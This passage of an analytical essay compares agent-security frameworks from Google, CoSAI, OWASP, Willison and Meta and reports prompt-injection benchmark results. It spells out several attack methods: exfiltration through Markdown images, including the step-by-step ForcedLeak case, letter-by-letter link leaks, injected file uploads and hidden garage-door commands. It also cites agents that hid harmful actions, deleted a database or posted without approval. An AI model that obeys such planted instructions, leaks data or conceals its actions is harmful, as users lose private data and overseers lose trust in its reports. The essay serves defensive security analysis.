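Google uses two layers of defence to put the principles into practice. The first is a set of policy engines, ordinary software that runs outside the model. When the agent tries to use a tool, the engine intercepts the request and checks it against rules. According to Díaz and colleagues, the rules can depend on whether the action involves money, whether it is reversible, and whether the agent has recently processed untrusted data. The engine then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it.

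In one of their examples, the engine blocks any purchase above $500 and asks for confirmation of those between $100 and $500. A $90 purchase would presumably go ahead. If an attacker got the agent to make ten of them, the engine would need to keep a running total to stop them.

Developers can test fixed rules and predict the result. But it is hard to write rules for a very large number of possible actions, and a rule often lacks the context to judge a case. Díaz and colleagues point out that sending an email after reading a document may be what the user asked for, or it may be data theft. Another of their rules stops the agent from emailing outsiders after it has processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. This rule would miss a newsletter from an address that nobody had flagged. If the developer extended it to all mail from strangers, the assistant would ask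 for approval constantly.

The second layer uses AI models to assess cases the rules don't cover. Developers can train the agent's own model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. They can add guard models, usually smaller, that look for signs of an attack in inputs and outputs. A model can also review the agent's plan and estimate how likely it is to end badly. These defences can recognise suspicious patterns that the rules miss, and they make attacks harder. However, new attacks can still get past them, and it is hard to predict when they will fail. Díaz and colleagues consider them inadequate on their own where critical or irreversible actions require absolute guarantees.

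Díaz and colleagues argue for using both because the rules cap the worst outcome while the models handle cases that depend on context. An attack can still succeed if it stays within the rules and also gets past the models. Suppose a user lets an agent email summaries to colleagues, and a planted instruction makes it add salary figures to one of them. The recipients are allowed, so the policy engine lets the email through, and the outcome depends on whether a model detects the figures. Google also tests its defences continuously with simulated attacks and variations on known ones. But Díaz and colleagues don't give figures for how often attacks get past either layer or both, so their case rests on reasoning about how each layer fails.

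For agents that can change live systems, Google's 2026 developer guidance relies mainly on fixed controls. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, write that traditional perimeter security can't monitor such an agent's internal behavior. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes the attack that Google demonstrated. A customer with a $149 order tells the agent to issue a $10,000 refund and run code that exposes the server's settings, which can include secret keys.

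Google doesn't treat an instruction like "never refund more than the order's value" as a hard boundary, because an injection can bypass it and a model update can change how the model responds to it. Google's design assumes that someone may trick the model and puts three layers of security outside the model, including cryptographic signatures for database changes and isolated environments for code.

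### The paper's place in SAIF

The original 2023 SAIF covered AI systems in general, and Google later added the SAIF Risk Map. According to Google Cloud, the map divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, and shows where 15 common risks occur and which controls address them. One of the risks is insecure model output, and Google gives input and output validation as an example of a control for it.

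Agents fit awkwardly into this kind of map, because their main dangers come from what they do in other systems. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* announced SAIF 2.0, which adds a risk map for agents and guidance on controlling their risks. The company's *Focus on Agents* page presents the agent map as an extension of the original and refers readers to the paper by Díaz and colleagues for a fuller discussion.

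Google's claims about its own products also changed. In their abstract, Díaz and colleagues call the framework "aspirational" and say it reflects Google's current thinking and the direction of its efforts, so a Google product that fell short of the principles in May 2025 would not have contradicted the paper. With SAIF 2.0, Google said it was rolling out security capabilities across its agents to make them apply the three principles. Outsiders can compare that claim with what Google publishes when it launches its agents.

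Google DeepMind has since addressed the subject more broadly in "Three Layers of Agent Security", a paper for policymakers that covers single agents, systems of several agents and the wider ecosystem, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*.

### CoSAI's three principles

CoSAI's technical steering committee approved its Principles for Secure-by-Design Agentic Systems on 14 July 2025, two months after Google's paper. In the wording of CoSAI (2025), agentic systems are:

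- "Human-governed and Accountable". This includes "meaningful control with clear, shared accountability throughout their lifecycle", as well as "well-defined boundaries on authority".
- "Bounded and Resilient". Developers should give them "strict, purpose-specific entitlements on capabilities and resource access", protect them with robust defences and define in advance how they will fail.
- "Transparent and Verifiable". They should produce "comprehensive telemetry of inputs, plans, decisions, communications, and outputs", and their operators should control the supply chain behind them.

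CoSAI defines meaningful control as people's ability to understand and predict an AI system's decisions and to intervene in them effectively. Telemetry here means records that a system produces about its own operation. The headings match Google's almost one for one, but the details differ:

| Point | Google, May 2025 | CoSAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a controller's instructions from other text | The system must do so reliably | No explicit requirement |
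| Human approval | Confirmation of critical or irreversible actions | Review above risk-based thresholds |
| Division of responsibility | Not set out | Agreed before anyone selects a model or starts development |
| Permissions | Follow the purpose and the current request | Follow the purpose |
| Behaviour when the agent fails | Not set out | Defined in advance |
| Recording of plans | Where feasible | No such qualification |
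| Display for users | Sources and intended actions | No explicit requirement |
| Origin of models, tools and data | Warning about third-party tools | Verifiable provenance |

CoSAI is more cautious than Google about relying on human approval. In the post that introduced the principles, CoSAI (2025) warns that too much reliance on it can lead to control fatigue, where people approve requests without thinking and the safeguard becomes "security theater". It advises organisations to set the rules for an agent and reserve direct intervention for risky or unusual events. Because Google names types of action that need confirmation, CoSAI's advice leaves a company more room to let its email assistant send messages unattended.

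CoSAI calls for automated checks that each action stays within the agent's defined authority, while Google calls for limiting that authority to what each request needs. Under CoSAI's July 2025 text, an assistant meant to manage mail could keep its permission to send while it summarised the newsletter, so the forwarding request might pass the check. Under Google's principle, the assistant would not have had permission to send mail during that task.

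CoSAI adds two things that Google's paper lacks. It asks developers to choose in advance what a failing agent should do, such as stop, fall back to a few predictable functions, or fail quickly before it causes more trouble. It also asks model producers, agent developers, service implementers and users to agree on who is accountable for what. If the email assistant leaks a message, the company that made the model, the company that built the assistant and the customer who switched it on could each blame the others. An agreement would settle at least some of that dispute beforehand.

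### How independent CoSAI's agreement is

CoSAI's principles are unsurprisingly similar to Google's. Google is one of the coalition's premier sponsors and introduces it on the SAIF page under the words "Expanding SAIF with industry allies". When Google announced CoSAI, Adkins and Venables wrote that putting a framework like SAIF into operation required close collaboration and a forum for it.

Google donated SAIF material to CoSAI two months after CoSAI approved its principles, so the donation can't explain their wording. The donation included the Risk Map, which CoSAI will update and expand, according to OASIS Open. Because Google and CoSAI now share this map, one citing it in support of the other adds no new evidence.

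Google employees also helped with CoSAI's later papers. A Google employee was one of three editors of the coalition's January 2026 paper on tool connections, and the other two were from NVIDIA and Anthropic. The paper on agent identity had editors from Intel and Evinova, and a Google employee was one of its 17 named contributors.

CoSAI's departures from Google's text suggest that its members did more than copy it. Competing companies could agree on similar principles, which matters to a customer who wonders whether Google's advice merely suits Google's products. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the principles work. Least privilege, logging and human sign-off were standard security practice long before agents, so security teams that had never read Google's paper would probably have written similar principles.

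### CoSAI's later guidance on tools and identity

CoSAI's 2026 papers explain much more precisely what limited powers require. The January version of *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), which covers connections between models and tools, recommends giving each tool one clearly defined purpose. For example, a developer should offer a tool that runs one prepared database query rather than one that runs any query the model writes. Like OWASP, CoSAI also recommends removing write access when a task only needs reading.

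CoSAI uses the term "overreliance on the LLM" for the mistake of building a very permissive tool and trusting the model to use it properly. That trust can fail if prompt injection manipulates the model, the model makes an error of judgement, or someone later replaces it with a weaker model that lacks the same safeguards.

CoSAI illustrates the danger with a demonstration on Supabase, a database service. Researchers showed that instructions planted in a support ticket could make a coding tool such as Cursor expose private tables, because the tool's connection had direct access to the database. The ticket carried the attacker's instructions, as the newsletter did in the mailbox attack.

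A user typically gives an agent an access token, a string that proves the agent may act for the user. CoSAI tells developers not to pass this token on to other services, but to have each service exchange it for a new one with narrower rights. The exchange also leaves a record of who asked for what. CoSAI's *After RSAC 2026 the MCP security question everyone kept asking* connects this with a flaw at Asana in May 2025 that mixed data between organisations and affected up to 1,000 enterprises.

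CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) comes closest to Google's run-time limits. It recommends "zero standing privilege", under which an agent has no permanent access and receives short-lived rights for a particular task. It makes short-lived credentials mandatory for high-risk agents. When agents delegate work to other agents, rights should narrow at each step and must never exceed those of the person or agent that delegated the work. Withdrawing the original permission should also end every permission derived from it.

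The paper works this out for an agent that processes invoices. The agent can read invoices, read purchase orders and make payments within strict limits. When an accounts employee starts a session, the agent also receives a token that carries the employee's identity and rights, perhaps only for certain cost centres. A sample rule then allows a payment only if all of these conditions hold:

1. the request comes from the invoice agent, acting for an accounts-payable analyst;
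2. the amount is no more than 5,000;
3. the supplier is on an approved list;
4. the risk score is below 70.

Earlier in the paper, CoSAI describes an invoice agent with broad write access. An attacker uses prompt injection to make it alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments. The agent in the worked example has no credential for changing supplier records, so an attacker couldn't use it to add a false supplier to the approved list. A forged invoice in an approved supplier's name could still pass if the amount were small enough, which is presumably why CoSAI also wants monitoring for unusual payments.

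The same paper is somewhat firmer on approval than CoSAI's 2025 principles. It says that high-impact or irreversible actions should require a person's involvement or stronger checks, which is close to Google's wording from a year earlier.

### Shostack's complaint

Shostack responded to Google's principle "Agent powers must have limitations" with "Really? Thank you so much!" He admitted he was being snarky to make a point, and he found the paper useful overall. But his complaint about the heading is fair. Every program has some limits, even an assistant with full control of a mailbox, so the heading alone doesn't rule out any product.

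The text under the heading does rule out some designs. An agent fails if it can widen its own permissions, or if the user can't inspect or withdraw them. A general-purpose assistant also fails if it keeps every tool active during every request, which is a simple and tempting way to build one. The text is weaker where Díaz and colleagues tie powers to "intended purpose", which leaves the same loophole as OWASP's "intended operation". Matching permissions to the current request narrows that loophole, since the user writes the request.

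Shostack then contrasted Google's statement with MCP, where, he wrote, no one seemed to have said even this much. CoSAI has since told operators of MCP servers to run them with the minimum privileges necessary, in a January 2026 paper that an Anthropic employee co-edited. CoSAI also noted that the November 2025 version of the protocol had added native support for defining the scope of access.

He also wanted the paper to say more clearly which safety tests fall to Google and which to its customers. CoSAI calls for an agreed division of responsibility but doesn't set one for any particular product. He also asked whose interests an agent should serve. If Expedia uses Google's Gemini model to buy someone a ticket, the agent could follow the wishes of the traveller, Expedia or Google. Díaz and colleagues define alignment by the user's intent, and Google defines rogue actions the same way in its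 self-assessment. But the paper also counts "policy-violating" behaviour as rogue, so an agent that obeyed the traveller and broke Expedia's policy would be both aligned and rogue.

### The four demands

Google and CoSAI both use the agent's purpose and the risk tolerance of the people it serves as a baseline. Google adds the current request. A baseline built on need can show that an agent has unnecessary power, but not that its risk has risen over time. Risk tolerance also varies among people, so the same feature could pass for a student and fail for a lawyer with confidential mail.

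CoSAI offers something closer to a before-and-after comparison in its identity paper, which sorts uses of agents by capability and risk:

| Capability | Risk | CoSAI's example | Some of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Answering public questions | Narrow, short-lived accounts; basic logging |
| High | Low | Internal automation on low-impact data | Short-lived, narrow tokens; detection of unusual access |
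| Low | High | Read-only access to sensitive data | Credentials for one task, issued when needed |
| High | High | Financial operations, processing of personal data | All of CoSAI's identity controls, with human involvement |

A chat assistant that only answers general questions belongs in the low-capability, low-risk class. Once it can read a mailbox, it moves to high risk because it has access to sensitive data. If it also plans several steps and sends messages, it moves to high capability too. A customer could say that a feature adds significant risk when it moves the product into a stricter class. CoSAI doesn't propose this use, and it describes its classes more through examples than definitions, but they give outside judges a common starting point.

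Google's threshold for human confirmation is unclear. Nobody can reliably unsend an email, so "irreversible" could cover every message the assistant sends. But Díaz and colleagues' examples, such as large deletions and significant payments, are much more serious than a routine email. Two judges could therefore disagree about whether an assistant that sends routine replies without asking passes the test.

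Outsiders can check confirmation prompts and access requests by trying the product, but run-time limits are much harder to verify. A tester could send herself an email with a hidden instruction to forward mail, ask the AI for a summary and find that nothing was forwarded. She wouldn't know whether the system had switched off the sending tool or the model had ignored the instruction that time. CoSAI wants organisations to be able to show from their logs which agents were active, what each was allowed to do and for whom it acted. This would help an auditor or regulator with access to the company, but customers normally can't see the logs.

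CoSAI handles later changes to an agent better than Google does. Google's policy engines judge each action as it happens, which helps if someone has already classified a new tool, but Díaz and colleagues don't say which changes call for a new review. In its identity paper, CoSAI says agents should move to stricter controls as they evolve or their access expands. For agents that need higher assurance, it also calls for a signed record of the approved code and model. If the running model doesn't match the record, the system blocks high-impact actions and starts to revoke the agent's access.

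## How the criteria relate to the test of private data, untrusted content and outbound channel

OWASP, Google and CoSAI all compare an agent's powers with what the agent is for. Simon Willison left purpose out of the test he proposed on 16 June 2025, a day after he published his review of Google's paper, *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025). In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he warned people not to combine three capabilities in one system:

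- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data".

An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three, he wrote, into fetching private data and sending it out.

### Why all three parts have to meet

In the newsletter attack on the email feature, the newsletter is the untrusted content, the password-reset message is the private data, and the sending tool is the outbound channel. The theft fails if any one of them is missing. An assistant that reads only the user's own notes never reads the attacker's instruction. One that works on an empty test mailbox may obey the instruction but finds nothing to steal. An assistant with no way to send anything out can find the reset message but can't pass it to the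 attacker.

Willison doesn't rely on the model to refuse an attacker's instructions, because it can't reliably tell who wrote the instructions it reads. He distrusts products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because that rate is too low for web security, where an attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the outbound channel is generally the easiest part to remove. It is also the hardest to list completely, because any tool that can request a web page, load an image or show a link for the user to click can carry data out in the web address. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, could by default contact only a short list of websites, but the list included Anthropic's service for developers. In January 2026 the security firm Prompt Armor showed that an injected instruction could make the agent upload the user's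 files to that service with the attacker's access key, so that the attacker could collect them.

A single tool can contain all three parts. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, access private repositories, and publish changes that outsiders can see. More often, the user brings the parts together by connecting several tools that are each harmless alone. An assessment therefore has to cover the whole system, not only the new feature.

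The test works well for comparing a system before and after a new feature. If an assistant can already read a user's private files and the developer lets it browse the web, that one feature adds both untrusted content and an outbound channel, so the result changes. Once a system has all three parts, though, the test can't detect added risk. Connecting a medical record to an assistant that already reads and sends mail doesn't change the result, although the possible loss is much bigger.

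### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, builds on Willison's test and on a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser. It applies "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Until then, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
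- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering another system, for example by deleting a file or editing a setting. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition because his own test covers only data theft, and injected instructions can cause worse harm. Property B is also wider than his "private data". The diagram that accompanies the rule lists production settings, configuration files and source code under it (Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*).

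Meta doesn't forbid an agent from having A, B and C in one session, but says such an agent should not operate autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Willison's test makes no exception for supervised agents, although he would presumably worry less about a message the user has read before sending.

Counting the properties per session allows some useful designs. Meta describes an agent that starts by browsing the internet and then switches permanently to internal systems with its communication disabled. An attacker's text may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send data out. However, an injection can survive the session, for example in the agent's memory, so a judge who counts each session separately could miss an attack that spans two. Meta also doesn't define "state" precisely, and a commentator on mbgsec's *Agents Rule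 of Two* (2025) asked whether it includes the agent's internal state. If it does, an agent that only writes notes to itself already has property C.

Meta also corrected its diagram, which at first labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that untrusted input and the power to change state can together cause harm even without private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and one of the rule's authors explained that B covers any sensitive system. An agent without B may therefore change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment.

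Any system that fails Willison's test within one session also has all three of Meta's properties, since each of Meta's categories contains the corresponding one of his. The reverse doesn't hold. If the email feature had no outbound channel but the assistant could delete messages, it would pass Willison's test but not the Rule of Two.

### Presence and excess

OWASP considers functionality or permissions excessive when an agent has powers its purpose doesn't need. An agent fails Willison's test when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an outbound channel, whether or not its purpose needs them. So an agent with only the powers it needs can still fail his test if it needs all three, and one with many unneeded powers can pass if it lacks one of the three. Excessive autonomy depends on whether anyone independently approves a high-impact action, rather than on which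 powers the agent has.

Rewriting the product description can change OWASP's verdict but not Willison's. His test does have a weak point in the word "untrusted". A company that treats mail from existing contacts as trusted could claim that its assistant never sees untrusted content, although attackers do break into contacts' accounts. Outsiders can dispute that claim publicly because it concerns who can write to the mailbox, not what the company intended.

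### Four features

A mail assistant might read incoming messages, answer routine ones and ask before doing anything unusual. It needs every tool and permission it has, so it passes OWASP's test as long as a routine reply doesn't count as a high-impact action. It also has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an outbound channel, the three parts of Willison's test.

A demonstration from July 2026 shows that an attacker can steal data using only functions an assistant needs. Claude's chat assistant remembered things from past conversations and had a tool for opening web pages. Anthropic had restricted the tool to addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned. This stopped the obvious attack, in which injected text tells the model to add private details to the end of an address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. As Willison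 recounts, Ayush Paul built a website that claimed to need the assistant's help with verifying its user. It told the assistant to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time, and each link the assistant opened gave the site another letter. Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, stopped the tool from following such links.

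Someone checking for excessive agency would probably have found nothing wrong with this assistant. A tool that reads the web has an obvious reason to follow links, and hardly anyone would consider opening a page a high-impact action. OWASP advises developers to leave out a tool that fetches web addresses if the system doesn't need one, and to avoid open-ended tools of that kind where possible, but that advice doesn't help with an assistant whose job is to read the web.

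Paul's attack and the other data thefts this section describes from Willison's collection were researchers' demonstrations. Willison's 2025 post lists 14 earlier cases between April 2023 and February 2025, and vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outbound channel. In September 2025 he told *The Economist* that nobody had yet had millions of dollars stolen this way. These cases show that systems with all three parts are open to attack, but they provide much less evidence of how often criminals take advantage.

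An agent might answer questions about a company's own documents, reading nothing written by strangers and having no way to send data out. If its account can also delete files, which the job doesn't require, it could misread a request and delete a folder. OWASP's criterion would flag that unneeded permission before anything went wrong, as would Google's and CoSAI's principles, which tie an agent's powers to its purpose. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential might let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take.

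The agent passes Willison's test because it isn't exposed to untrusted content and has no outbound channel. It also passes the Rule of Two, because it has properties B and C but not A. However, Meta's post says that satisfying the rule isn't enough to protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

The Replit agent's deletion of a production database is an example of damage without an attacker, although there is no evidence that the agent's permission to delete was unnecessary. According to hackernoobtips (2026), an internal agent at Meta posted bad advice on a company forum without human approval in March 2026. The resulting events exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorised employees for about two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The account involves no attacker, but it comes from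 a tutorial blog and not a first-hand report, so its details deserve caution. If it is right, the fault was excessive autonomy, which neither Willison's test nor the Rule of Two would have detected in an agent that read only internal material.

Finally, a house assistant might hold no private data but look things up on the web and operate the lights, the heating and the garage door. If someone planted an instruction to open the garage on a weather page, the assistant could follow it when the user asked about tomorrow's rain. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack from a public competition, in which one injected text ordered an agent to activate a garage door before pursuing any other goal.

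The assistant passes Willison's test because there is no private data to steal. Under the Rule of Two, the result depends on whether a garage door is a sensitive system, and for the people who live there it surely is. Under OWASP's criteria, it depends on whether opening the door counts as a high-impact action. Google's criteria give the clearest reason to object, because their run-time limits would have disabled the door control while the assistant was answering a question about the weather.

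Another scenario from the competition shows why Meta's addition matters for ordinary office work. An agent was checking for urgent mail when a fake marketing email told it to mark a critical contract-deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. Nothing left the mailbox, but the user could have missed the deadline. An assistant without any outbound channel would pass Willison's test and still be open to this attack. The Rule of Two would flag that assistant, because marking a message as read changes state.

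### The leak in the display

A summariser that can only read mail can still leak data if the app that displays its summaries loads images from the internet. This is true even though it looks like the safest product in this group and OWASP recommends the design for its own mailbox scenario. Willison, in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes the usual method, which relies on Markdown, a simple text format that many chat apps display as headings, links and pictures. The injected instruction gets the model to write an image link whose address contains the private data. When the app tries to show the picture, it sends the address to the attacker's server.

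Researchers at Noma Security demonstrated this against Salesforce's AgentForce in September 2025, in an attack they called ForcedLeak:

1. The attacker fills in a company's public web form for sales enquiries and hides instructions in it.
2. An employee asks the AI about that enquiry.
3. The model looks up the email addresses of the company's sales leads.
4. It ends its answer with an image link that contains those addresses.
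5. The employee's screen requests the image, and the addresses arrive in the log of the attacker's server.

As a safeguard, Salesforce allowed the page to load images only from listed sites. But the list still contained a domain whose registration had expired, and the researchers registered it. Salesforce then corrected the list and stopped its agent from generating links to untrusted addresses.

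The summariser does not have excessive agency in OWASP's sense, because it has no sending function, its account can only read, and it takes no high-impact action. OWASP covers the problem in another entry, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, which is about model output that a developer passes on without enough checking. In one scenario there, a prompt injection on a web page makes a summariser collect sensitive content from the site or the user's conversation and send it, encoded, to the attacker's server. OWASP recommends strict rules about what a page may load. Salesforce had a rule of this kind but let it go out of date.

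Google discusses the problem under response rendering, when an app formats the model's answer for the screen. Díaz and colleagues call robust sanitisation at that stage crucial, and tell developers to ask how the app validates the web addresses an agent produces. But this advice appears in their description of how agents work, not in the three principles. An agent with a human controller, limited powers and a complete log could still leak data through an image.

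Someone who treats "excessive agency" or "Google's three principles" as the complete guidance will therefore miss the leak, although OWASP's full Top 10 includes it. Willison's test covers it directly because he counts loading an image as external communication. Anyone applying the Rule of Two has to decide whether the display is part of the agent, because property C is about what "an agent" can do, and here the app requests the image.

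Companies that know about the gap don't always close it. In November 2025, six months after Díaz and colleagues published their advice, a researcher who reported this kind of image leak in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, said Google had marked his report as intended behaviour. Google's page for security researchers, however, listed data theft through Antigravity's browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix.

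An image can also turn a seemingly harmless permission into an outbound channel, so checking only who receives a message can miss the risk. In May 2026, researchers showed that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. The inbox displayed external images, so opening such a message could send the attacker a link for downloading the user's files.

A customer can test for this leak fairly easily by asking the assistant to include a picture from a web server she controls and checking whether the server receives a request. A request proves that the channel is open, but the absence of one doesn't prove that it is closed, since the app may allow some other address, as Salesforce's did.

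In the table, "Fails" means that the criterion flags the feature. The column for Google and CoSAI leaves out Google's requirement that an agent reliably distinguish its controller's instructions from other text, because every agent that reads strangers' text would fail it.

| Feature | OWASP's excessive agency | Google and CoSAI | Willison's three-part test | Meta's Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
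| Mail assistant that reads and replies | Passes if routine replies aren't high-impact: the task needs every power | Passes on powers; unclear whether routine replies need confirmation | Fails: private mail, strangers' messages and a sending tool | Fails unless supervised: A, B and C |
| Document agent with a needless delete right | Fails: functionality and permissions exceed the purpose | Fails: powers exceed the purpose | Passes: no untrusted content or outbound channel | Passes: B and C only |
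| Read-only mail summariser whose display loads remote images | Passes; the leak belongs to improper output handling | Passes on powers; Google treats the leak under response rendering | Fails: the image request is an outbound channel | Fails if the display counts as part of the agent |
| House assistant that reads web pages and opens the garage | Fails only if opening the door is high-impact and needs no approval | Fails Google's run-time limits; may pass CoSAI's test of purpose | Passes: no private data | Fails if the door is a sensitive system |

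No two columns agree on every row. The mail assistant and the document agent show that a feature can fail OWASP's test and pass Willison's, or the reverse. The Rule of Two comes closest to catching everything an attacker could do, but the document agent passes it and can cause damage without an attacker.

### How often models still follow injected instructions

Willison, Meta, OWASP and Google all assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. OWASP and Google also worry about ordinary mistakes. Published attack success rates from 2025 and 2026 range from zero to more than 90%, mostly because researchers tested very different attacks.

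Attacks that don't adapt tend to have the lowest success rates. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 11 models by planting one fixed message in a tool's output. The message was written as if it came from the user and asked the agent to complete the attacker's goal first, for example by forwarding a security code. On two sets of tasks, the attack succeeded in 0% to about 45% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. Newer models can do much better. On one of the sets, the attack succeeded in 17.9% of runs against DeepSeek V4 Flash and in none of 949 against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

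Reflection also lowered the attack success rate with a short instruction telling the agent to treat tool outputs as data and take orders only from the user. On the same set of tasks, the rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1% against Inkling 1T, the most vulnerable model, and from 3.1% to 0.3% against Reflection's own Beam. The report adds that these figures don't show resistance to attackers who adjust their text to the model or to the instruction.

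In *INFUSE* (2026), another injection benchmark, an AI judge classed 19.6% of attack runs as compromised on average, and a simpler automatic check gave 15.4%. The agents had no added defences, and some of the models were older and smaller, such as GPT-4o-mini, so the average doesn't describe the best current systems.

People find weaknesses that testing with a fixed message misses. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave no sign of it in its final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

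These rates understate how often the models obeyed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those it also hid what it had done. The more robust models took it in 1% to 3% of attempts. However, unlike most real attackers, the participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

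A rate per attempt also hides how failures cluster. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or about 324 in each if they were spread evenly. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a scenario would be 1 − 0.995^324, or about 80%, so attackers should have succeeded in around 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. The model evidently resisted attacks better in some scenarios than in others, so its average rate is a poor guide to the risk in any particular product, such as a mail assistant, which might be among the stronger or the weaker cases.

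The competition also offers evidence of progress. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the competing models and two others. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But more capable models weren't reliably more resistant. The correlation between the models' scores on a science test and their failure rates was weak and not statistically significant.

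Attackers do best when they adapt to the defence. Willison summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Automated attacks, revised until something worked, got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, and human attackers beat all 12. Attacks had almost never succeeded in the original tests of most of these defences, so a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a system will hold up.

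The Beam report contains the same contrast within one model. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, also tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual injections rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios a persistent search found one that worked. Gray Swan had trained that attacker against Claude models, so comparisons between models need care.

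The strongest result on the other side concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most plans. In this mode, an automated check replaces most requests for the user's permission. According to Willison, Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest models. One of the developers wrote that they should have called the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

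Willison would like this to be true but wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack he doesn't think auto mode could stop, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a second package before running the tests. The second package is malicious and steals all the data it can reach. The request looks like ordinary programming work, so little about it would lead the model to refuse. No successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But attackers don't pick their attempts at random from a test set, so that limit holds only for attacks like the ones Trajectory Labs tried.

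### What lower success rates change

Lower attack success rates affect the Rule of Two most directly, because Meta meant it to apply only until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. The published evidence doesn't yet show that they can. The near-zero results come from fixed attacks or from a test that the developer paid for, and persistent attackers still got through in Gray Swan's tests of Beam.

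Even a low success rate can produce many victims when attacks cost almost nothing. If an injected newsletter worked on 0.5% of assistants, an attacker who sent it to 100,000 users would succeed against 500. A mass mailing would probably do worse, since the attacker couldn't study each conversation in advance, but they could send a new version every week.

Willison's test is yes-or-no, so the mail assistant would still fail it with a model ten times harder to fool. That is reasonable if the test describes what could happen, but less so if people read it as a measure of how much harm to expect. Two products with the same three parts can differ greatly in risk, so a customer choosing between them has good reason to ask for the results of adaptive attacks as well.

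OWASP's criterion depends less on these figures because it also covers mistakes that involve no attacker, which injection tests don't measure. For example, Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes an OpenAI report about models in training that subverted themselves through their own summaries. Agent systems produce these summaries when a conversation grows too long for the model to hold, and the model then continues from the summary. Because the summaries come from inside the system, a judge looking for untrusted content in emails and web pages would overlook them.

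Whether a remedy is worthwhile also depends on what the user loses. Removing the document agent's unneeded delete right takes nothing from the user, so it makes sense even if the agent makes only one serious mistake in a million tasks. Blocking remote images in the summariser takes away very little. But removing any of the mail assistant's three parts takes away something people want. For that assistant, a lower success rate is a real argument against following Willison's test strictly, and a developer could fairly say that the remaining risk is worth the convenience.

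In June 2026 OpenAI began to roll out Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's outbound requests with fixed rules but leaves untrusted content and private data in place. According to OpenAI's help page, injected text could still affect the accuracy of an answer, so the mode addresses data theft but not every harm an injection can do. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the mode isn't meant for everyone and recommended it to people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle. Willison welcomed the mode and said it implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a sufficiently determined attacker.

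## Whether human approval and logging count as limits

A mail assistant that reads and answers strangers' messages needs every power it has, but its developer can still require the user's approval before it sends anything and log what it does. OWASP, Google and CoSAI disagree more about these two safeguards than about limits on powers.

OWASP lists human approval of high-impact actions among the measures that "can prevent" excessive agency. It lists logging separately, among measures that limit the damage but don't prevent excessive agency. Writing for Google, Díaz and colleagues also want people to confirm critical or irreversible actions, but they make observability a core principle equal to limited powers. CoSAI asks for even fuller records and is more cautious about approval, because reviewers tire and waiting for them slows agents down.

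This disagreement matters because some features pass only if their safeguards count as limits. If approval counts, the mail assistant can satisfy both OWASP's criterion and Meta's Rule of Two. If logging counts too, almost any feature could pass once its developer turned on logging.

### Seeing and understanding the request

Suppose the malicious newsletter makes the assistant try to forward a password-reset message. A prompt appears, the user presses "no", and the theft fails. Approval works as a limit if four things are true:

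1. The user sees the request before the action happens.
2. The user understands what the action will do.
3. The user has the time and attention to judge it.
4. The user can refuse without losing what they wanted from the assistant.

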